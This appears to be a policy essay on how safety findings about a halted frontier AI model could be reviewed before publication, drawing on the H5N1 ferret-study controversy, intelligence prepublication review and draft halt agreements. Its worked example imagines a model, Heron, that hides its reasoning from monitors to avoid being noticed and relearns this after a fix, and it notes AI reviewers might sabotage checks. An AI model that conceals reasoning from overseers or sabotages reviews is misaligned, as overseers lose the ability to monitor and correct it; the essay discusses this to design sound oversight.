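H5N1 bird flu has killed many of the people known to have caught it, but it doesn't spread easily between humans. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. Fouchier altered the wild virus and let it evolve in the ferrets. Kawaoka put one gene from H5N1 into a milder flu virus.

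The US government, which had commissioned and funded this work, sent both manuscripts to members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, on October 12, 2011. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes more than five weeks of deliberation, with hundreds of emails and over 24 hours of conference calls. On November 21, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. One member said they didn't want to "put a recipe out there". The board had never recommended such a restriction before.

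The board could only advise. An unsigned timeline, *H5N1*, notes that the board needed the cooperation of the editors of *Nature* and *Science*, where the researchers had submitted the papers. The US health department accepted the advice in December, but officials then couldn't work out how to implement it.

Restricting the full papers required a way to decide who could have them and to send them abroad without letting them spread further. Francis Collins, the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the board in March that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up such a system quickly. A restriction could also have damaged a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu samples and information. Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, might have concluded that America was hiding results that could help it.

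This left only publishing in full or not publishing at all. In February, a group of mostly academic flu researchers had held a closed meeting at the World Health Organization and recommended full publication. The authors had also revised their manuscripts and explained that the altered viruses didn't necessarily kill ferrets, which some people had misunderstood.

The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012. All its voting members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, but they voted only 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised data wouldn't let anyone misuse the research in the near future, and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought Fouchier's data could directly help someone make a dangerous virus, and doubted the health benefits would come soon. The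 majority still wanted changes to his paper, and asked him to leave out any further information that would help someone make a virus both deadly and able to spread through the air.

The health secretary accepted the board's advice on April 20, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. Kawaoka's paper came out in early May, nearly seven months after the board first received it, and the journal expected to publish Fouchier's within weeks.

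The second vote may not have been a fair test of the first. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the March presentations favoured publication and called the classified security briefing useless. The NIH had funded the research, managed the board and given grants to many of its members. One of them, Michael Imperiale, admitted that the thought of offending the NIH had crossed his mind, but said he voted his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute in charge of the research, dismissed the idea of revenge as "preposterous".

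The board also got involved too late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so people knew what he had achieved before any reviewer saw the paper. In 2007 the board had recommended identifying risky projects at the earliest stage, but researchers resisted new rules and the recommendation had little effect. During the March meeting, the government finally told its agencies to look for such risks in the research they funded.

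Both sides of the board agreed that scientists urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate reason to see them. The bird-flu episode suggests that people can't set up a new international channel in the few months between receiving a paper and publishing it, though it doesn't prove that selective sharing can't work. AI companies already have the Frontier Model Forum, but it doesn't reach every developer that might need a finding.

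### Former intelligence officers

People who have worked for US intelligence agencies must submit relevant writing, including fiction, to reviewers who remove classified information. This duty lasts for life. According to the CIA's *Publications Review Board*, they must submit a draft before showing it to anyone who isn't authorised to see secrets, even a co-author, an editor or a family member.

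*Edgar v. Haines* (Niemeyer, 2021), a federal appeals court opinion, describes the rules at four agencies, each of which has a target time for review.

| Agency | Target |
|---|---|
| CIA | 30 days as a general rule, longer for long or complex works |
| Department of Defense | Authors submit articles at least 10 working days before publication, and books at least 30 |
| NSA | 25 days |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 30 days, "as priorities and resources allow" |

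These targets don't bind the reviewers, and some reviews have taken far longer. Richard Immerman, a historian and former intelligence official, submitted a book in January 2013 and heard back in July. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, said the agency took eleven months to review his book *Whistleblower at the CIA*, while his earlier reviews had typically taken less than two. He believed the agency's changes were meant to spare it embarrassment. Both men gave these accounts in a lawsuit, and the court didn't need to decide whether they were true.

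Heavy workloads probably explain part of the delay. Rebecca H. (2016) reports in *The "Right to Write" in the Information Age*, published in the CIA's own journal, that the CIA board's reviews rose from 42 in 1977 to more than 1,800 in 2010. According to ClearanceJobs, a 2015 CIA overview put the average reviewer's load at more than 736 pages a day. Over eight hours, that is about one page every 39 seconds.

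Reviewers have also been inconsistent. Rebecca H. describes authors who resubmitted passages that the CIA had already cleared and found that it now wanted to cut them. The board had no complete, searchable record of its past decisions, a problem that the CIA's inspector general raised in 2009. Standards also changed with the agency's leaders. The board allowed very little under Porter Goss and much more under several other directors.

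Authors who challenge cuts often get some of them reversed. The CIA demanded more than 300 deletions from a 1970s book by Victor Marchetti, a former officer, but legal negotiations reduced this to 168. Immerman appealed within the agencies and published about 80% of what they had removed. If so many cuts were unnecessary, authors who don't appeal probably lose harmless material. Timothy Edgar, who also sued, said he accepted his cuts to avoid delay and stay on good terms with the reviewers.

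All four agencies hear appeals internally, so authors have to go to court for an independent decision. The cryptographers' five-person appeal panel was more independent, because someone other than the NSA would have chosen most of its members. But it could only make recommendations, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it.

### What free-speech law allows

In American law, a prior restraint is an order that stops someone from publishing. Courts are much more suspicious of these orders than of punishment after publication, because the public never sees what a censor has blocked. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It ruled that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint.

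Lexplug's study guide *United States v. Progressive, Inc* treats Warren's ruling as evidence that this protection isn't absolute, especially where a specific law covers the information and the possible harm is catastrophic. But a single trial judge's temporary order is weak support for a new system of censorship. If the government tried to stop an independent researcher from publishing something about AI, it would have no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act to rely on. Even with such a law, nobody knows how the Supreme Court would rule.

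The law treats people who agreed to review in exchange for access very differently. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in the 1970s without submitting it for review. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld his agreement with the agency and let the government take the book's profits. Immerman, Goodman, Edgar and two others challenged the whole system in a 2019 complaint, *Edgar et al v. Coats et al*. They argued that any such review must have clear standards and strict time limits and apply only to people entrusted with the most closely held secrets. The appeals court disagreed in 2021 and found the existing rules "reasonable". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022 (Unredacted, *SCOTUS Refusal to Hear Prepublication Review Case Highlights Need for the Director*, 2022).

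A researcher who signed a similar agreement before studying a halted model could therefore struggle to challenge the review in court. Courts wouldn't necessarily require firm deadlines or an outside appeal, so researchers who wanted these would have to get them written into the agreement before signing.

An agreement binds only the people who sign it. Rebecca H. notes that courts haven't let the CIA use its secrecy agreements to stop third parties from publishing. Someone who discovered the same mechanism in an openly available model could publish it, and a journalist who received a leaked finding would have much stronger protection than the researcher who leaked it.

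The intelligence cases are also an imperfect guide because they concern government secrets, whereas a halted model would more likely belong to a company. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it generally wouldn't prevent a company from using contracts to require its staff and visiting researchers to accept review. If the government ordered the company to impose that review, the researchers could argue that the order was indirect censorship. A court might accept the argument, particularly if the government had never given the researchers any of its secrets.

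## How would a review before publication work, step by step?

Researchers would submit their findings for review. Clearly harmless ones would be released after a quick screening, and experts would decide how much of the rest to release and to whom. Authors could appeal, and reviewers would later reconsider withheld papers. No existing proposal covers all of these steps. The most detailed plan for a halt would ban the publication of some AI research, but it doesn't make clear which safety research on a halted model scientists could do or publish.

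### What the draft agreement would control

Article VIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify all such work as controlled or prohibited. Countries would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. Nobody could do prohibited research, or help others do it by funding, teaching or publishing it.

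The ban on publishing therefore applies only to prohibited research. For controlled research, the draft has no rule on whether scientists need the division's permission to publish, how long the division may take to decide, or how scientists could appeal. They could at least ask the division which class their work belongs to, which might settle many cases before anyone writes a paper.

Article IX covers accidental discoveries, such as when a researcher looking for the cause of a model's deception finds a better way to train models. Each country would need an agency with a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries, and the Research Controls division would receive the reports. But each country's agency would also punish people for doing restricted research. Article IX has no exemption for those who report themselves, so some researchers might delete the result and say nothing.

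The reports might also be shared more widely than their authors would like. Article X requires the agreement's technical body, which includes the Research Controls division, to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. Both governments would presumably learn of an accidental discovery, and they could make more use of it than almost anyone else.

### Where safety research falls

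Scher and colleagues want alignment research to flourish during the halt. One of their possible conditions for ending the halt is that the field has a years-long record of solving alignment problems. Yet Article VIII doesn't mention alignment or interpretability. It restricts research according to its effect, and it covers training methods that would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing needed.

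An earlier version, published online as *Article VIII*, was broader and restricted any improvement to frontier methods that made models more capable or AI development more efficient, however small the gain. H3, the network design that grew partly out of interpretability research, would probably have been restricted under that wording, but its modest gain might have been acceptable under the later one.

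It is also unclear whether the agreement restricts research on elicitation. Its definition of frontier methods excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change a model's weights. But according to the commentary on Article VIII, the prohibition is expected to cover better algorithms for running a trained model as well as for training it. A better harness could therefore be either allowed or prohibited.

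New alignment training methods face a further obstacle, because the draft's list of approved techniques for training runs above 10²² operations wouldn't include them yet. Runs below that limit still allow a fair amount of fine-tuning. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, researchers could train a model with a trillion weights on about 1.7 billion tokens. A long reinforcement-learning run could easily exceed the limit, though. The technical body can make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, but the draft doesn't make clear whether testing a fix would qualify.

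### Review as a check on rule-breaking

Scher lists prepublication review among 28 possible ways to verify a ban on AI research. High-risk organisations, such as former frontier developers, would send their results on controlled topics to inspectors before publishing them, and automated classifiers could speed up the reading. In an informal ranking by priority, he places it eighth of twelve mechanisms for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, just behind reviewing research plans in advance. AI-assisted checks of the organisations' code come first.

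Scher's inspectors would check whether the research was banned, not whether publishing it would be dangerous, so a permitted study with a dangerous result could still pass. He also deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should ban, so his proposal can't settle whether safety research should be allowed.

He warns that bad actors could misuse verification mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do damage by applying restrictions badly. His short description of prepublication review doesn't mention a deadline, an appeal or a duty to give reasons, though each of these would make suppression harder.

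### A review board inside each company

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) proposes three procedural measures that AI companies could adopt without waiting for a government to act.

The first is a review board with at least one member each from the company's technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would skim each paper and let most of them through. They would read the others in full, then advise the company's leaders to publish, withhold or publish with cuts. Wasil and colleagues expected the workload to be manageable, since OpenAI's research page listed only 18 publications for 2022 and they thought a board would send three to ten decisions to full review.

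Authors would also fill in a questionnaire about the possible harms of publishing and the alternatives to full disclosure. One of its best questions is whether the company would find it easier to build a more powerful AI if another group had released the work and the company didn't already have it. Wasil and colleagues caution that people may treat the questionnaire as a formality, or use it to justify a decision they have already made.

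Their last proposal is a private repository. Researchers would store a sensitive paper there, time-stamped and encrypted, with a note on why they hadn't published it. If another team published much the same finding, the stored paper would come out too, showing who made the finding first. If nobody did so within a set period, the researchers could publish anyway. They could also appeal for an earlier release by arguing that the benefits, for instance to safety research, outweighed the risks.

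Wasil and colleagues let each company decide whether its board's verdict is binding. They admit that members might fear retaliation for opposing a paper that their bosses wanted to publish. With a halted model, members could also be pressured to block a paper, since a company hoping to end the halt would have little reason to publish evidence that the model was still dangerous.

The repository would work badly for a halted model. Outsiders can't study the model, so they might never publish the matching paper that triggers release. If they did find something similar in a smaller model, they would learn from the released paper that it also works in one of the most powerful models ever trained.

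### Submission

A workable procedure could combine parts of these proposals and add steps to fill the gaps. It would start when researchers wanted to share a result with anyone outside the research exemption. They would submit the paper with its figures, code, data and sample outputs, along with the questionnaire and a suggestion for who should see what. The rule would have to cover conference talks too, since Fouchier first revealed his bird-flu results in one.

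To protect the authors' claim to the discovery, the review office could publish a cryptographic hash of the submission, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can recover the text from the string. The authors could later release the paper and prove that they had written it by the date the office published the hash. Wasil and colleagues mention that Robert Hooke did something similar in the 17th century, when he published his law of springs as an anagram and kept the solution to himself.

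### Triage

Triage is a quick first sorting of papers into those that can be published and those that need a closer look. It saves time, but even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when few papers are sensitive.

Suppose authors submit 1,000 papers, of which 20 are sensitive. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 90% of the sensitive papers, so it catches 18 and misses 2. With 95% specificity, it passes 95% of the 980 harmless papers and flags the other 49. Reviewers then have 67 flagged papers to read, of which only about 27% are sensitive.

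A stricter classifier would miss fewer papers but create more work. At 99% sensitivity and 80% specificity, it would flag about 216 papers. Spot checks wouldn't help much, because reviewers who read 50 of the 933 papers the original classifier passed would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one of the two misses.

A much higher share of papers about halted models would probably be sensitive. If 20 out of 100 were sensitive, the same classifier would catch 18 and wrongly flag only 4. But a review office could have people read all 100, and probably should, since one miss could do lasting harm. Classifiers make more sense for the much larger field of controlled research that Scher has in mind.

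People would still need a rule for deciding which papers to send to the experts. They could send any paper that:

- explains an ability that no public model has
- describes a new way of training or prompting a model
- includes code, or a large number of the halted model's own answers

Everything else would need only a check for stray details, such as the number of layers in a figure. If the office used an AI system in the review, it shouldn't use the halted model or a closely related one. Scher suggests that AI systems checking code for violations might try to sabotage the check, and a deceptive model would have an obvious opportunity to do the same when reviewing papers about its own deception.

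### Who decides?

| Reviewers | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | They know the model and can rerun the experiments | Their employer has money at stake |
| A government agency | It can protect secrets and enforce its decisions | It might bury embarrassing results or exploit useful ones |
| An international body | Rival countries are more likely to trust it | Under the draft agreement, it would pass what it learned to the United States and China |
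| Outside scientists | They have less reason to protect the developer | They need clearance, and some may be the authors' competitors |

A mixed panel would probably work best. The developer's staff could answer questions and run experiments but not vote. If foreign reviewers took part, they could read the papers at the developer's premises but not take anything away. The draft agreement has a similar rule for inspectors of training runs, who may not remove data or storage devices.

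For an alignment method, the panel could ask the developer to compare a model's general ability before and after using it. Judging an explanation of how the model works is harder. Reviewers could build the mechanism into tiny networks to see if it helps, as the designers of H3 did. But if it did help, the reviewers would have invented a better architecture, and might have done prohibited research in the process. They would need permission for such tests and would have to guard the results even more carefully than the paper.

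They could also put the questionnaire's best question to engineers who build frontier models, since these engineers are the most likely to spot a useful trick. But they are also the most likely to use it once the halt ends, so retired engineers might be safer.

### Why separate reviews are risky

If several groups hold the same dangerous finding, it stays secret only as long as all of them withhold it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

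Suppose ten groups each have the finding, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65%. With 20 groups, it rises to 88%. Nobody has to be reckless for this to happen. The group that publishes is simply the one that most underestimates the danger or overestimates the benefit.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for instance by following the majority. For halted models, this is an argument for one shared review instead of a separate board in every company. The problem would be small if only one developer had the finding and much larger if several developers had halted similar models.

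A shared panel can make the opposite mistake if every member has a veto. Suppose five reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging any paper.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a dangerous paper | Chance of blocking a harmless paper |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one reviewer can block it | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting is a weaker compromise than it looks because reviewers don't make independent mistakes. They read the same paper and may have had similar training, so if one overlooks a danger, the others may well overlook it too. Members with different backgrounds would help more than extra members with the same background.

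A panel could use different voting rules for different findings. It might require a unanimous vote to release a training method but only a majority to release a warning about a flaw, because other developers may urgently need to know about it.

### What happens when time runs out?

Wasil and colleagues suggest that reviewers might have two weeks. That is probably enough to read a paper but not to repeat its experiments, so 30 days might be more realistic for difficult cases. The exact number of days may matter less than what happens when reviewers miss the deadline.

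If authors could publish whenever the panel missed its deadline, an overworked panel would eventually let something dangerous through. But requiring them to wait for approval would let officials block a paper by ignoring it. Former intelligence officers, whose reviews have only nonbinding time targets, have waited many months for a decision.

The draft agreement sets a time limit on a related decision, an emergency change to which research is restricted. The head of the technical body can make the change immediately, but it lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could refuse. The time limit is a sensible protection against overreach when officials change a rule, because they can restore the rule later. A similar limit on withholding a paper would be dangerous, because the paper could be published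 once the limit expired. Wasil and colleagues point out that released information can't be taken back, whereas a decision to withhold it can be reversed.

If the office missed a deadline, the paper could instead go straight to the appeal panel, which would have two more weeks. The paper would stay secret in the meantime, but the office could publish the number of deadlines it had missed so that the public would know about the delays.

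### Tiered release

The panel can publish a paper in full, withhold it, or use tiered release, which gives different readers different amounts of a finding.

| Tier | Who gets access | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone | The complete paper, code and data |
| Public summary | Everyone | The conclusion, the strength of the evidence and a note on what is missing |
| Limited sharing | Safety institutes and developers with similar models | Tests for the flaw and, where possible, a fix |
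| On-site access | A few cleared researchers | The method and raw results, with no copies to take home |
| Closed file | The authors and the review panel | Whatever would most help someone build a stronger model |

Parts of the same paper will often belong in different tiers. For example, the main conclusion might go in a public summary while the code stays in the closed file.

Each wider tier lets more people check and use the finding but makes a leak more likely. Wasil and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that each person has an independent 99.5% chance of keeping a secret. With *n* people, the chance of a leak is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 2% for 5 people, 10% for 20, 39% for 100 and 92% for 500. (Wasil and colleagues give 60% for 100 people, but that is roughly the chance that the secret is kept.) The true odds are unknown, and computer break-ins would raise them, but going from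 20 readers to 100 clearly increases the risk a lot.

The middle tiers are the hardest to set up, as the bird-flu case showed. For a halted model, the office would need to clear the researchers and agree with the developers on limits on use before the first paper arrived.

### Telling readers what is missing

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, deals with a similar problem. It requires frontier developers to publish certain safety documents, such as reports on new models. They may remove information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows. They must keep the uncut text for five years.

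Readers of a paper on a halted model should get at least this much. But SB 53 applies to a company's own safety documents, not to research papers in general, and it doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the cuts. It also lists trade secrets and public safety together as reasons for cuts. For a halted model, the notice should separate these reasons and say who asked for each cut, so that readers could see whether a developer had used a safety review to protect its business.

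The notice could reveal useful information to a rival. Someone who read "We removed a method for saving computing power" would know what to look for. The panel could use broader labels, such as "technical method, removed for safety", and give the exact reason to someone who has seen the full paper. That person could then tell the public whether the cuts mattered, as METR does now, but without the developer controlling what they said.

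### Appeal and later release

Appeals should go to a separate panel, since an appeal is worth little if the people who made the decision also hear it. The panel could have five members, most of them chosen by neither the developer nor the government that ordered the halt. Its members would need to see the full paper and the first panel's reasons. The authors should see those reasons too, since they already know the finding.

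Reviewers should be able to appeal for more secrecy. Because nobody can undo a release, any sensitive paper could be held for a week before publication so that a reviewer who was outvoted could ask the appeal panel to review it. A week is long enough to catch a serious mistake without delaying an urgent warning for long. The panel could skip the wait if the paper describes a flaw in a model that people are already using.

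Withheld papers also need regular reviews, perhaps every six months. Without them, a busy official would find it easiest to keep a paper withheld. At each review, the panel could ask whether someone else has published the finding, whether developers have fixed the flaw, and whether the halt is still in force. Releasing every paper on the day the halt ended would add to any sudden jump in capability that followed, so releases should be spread out.

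### One finding from start to finish

Imagine a halted model called Heron. It can work alone for weeks, which no public model can do, and it sometimes hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it. A team with a research exemption traces this hiding to a group of attention heads that keeps a list of unfinished goals and updates it as Heron works. One of those goals is to avoid being noticed. When the team blocks that goal, Heron hides its reasoning in 3% of tests, down from 28%.

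**Submission.** The team submits a 40-page paper, the code and 5,000 of Heron's answers. It writes on the questionnaire that the paper is unlikely to help a rival because the paper is about deception. The review office publishes a hash of the files.

**Triage.** An automatic classifier rates the paper as low-risk because it resembles many harmless papers on deception. But a person also reads every paper about a halted model, and this reader notices that the list of goals may be what allows Heron to work for weeks. No public model has that ability, so the reader sends the paper to the experts. The reader also finds a caption that reveals the number of layers.

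**Expert judgement.** The panel has five members: two university scientists, a government evaluator, a security specialist and a researcher from another country's safety institute. On an isolated machine, they train tiny networks to keep track of several goals at once. Ordinary networks fail, but networks with a built-in list succeed. The panel knows from H3 that success on a toy task may mean little in a large model. But if the list cut the cost of training by 30%, that would equal about four months of normal progress in AI methods. On day 24, the panel votes four to one against publishing the mechanism.

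**Outcome.** The public summary explains that Heron was pursuing a goal of avoiding attention, and that blocking the goal greatly reduced the behaviour. It also says that the panel removed a technical method for safety reasons and nothing for commercial reasons. Safety institutes receive a test for the hidden reasoning. Three cleared academics can study the mechanism at the developer's premises. Heron's answers and the panel's experiments go into the closed file.

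**Appeal.** The authors object that the test alone isn't enough, because other developers can't block the goal unless they know about the list. The appeal panel asks the safety institutes to run the test on the two existing models most like Heron, and one of them shows the same behaviour. The panel lets six members of that developer's safety team see the mechanism, on condition that they use it only to correct the flaw. If each of them is 99.5% likely to keep it secret, this adds about a 3% chance of a leak.

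**Later release.** Four months later, the academics find that the fix works less well than it seemed to. After further training, Heron stores the same goal somewhere else and starts hiding its reasoning again. The panel corrects the public summary the same week, because a government might otherwise rely on the fix when deciding whether to end the halt. The panel also warns the other developer.

After 20 months, a university team finds a similar list in a small open model and publishes it. The panel now has little reason to hide the mechanism, so it releases that part of the paper, and the hash proves that the original team found it first. The panel withholds the measurements from Heron because rivals would learn from them how well the mechanism works in a much larger model.
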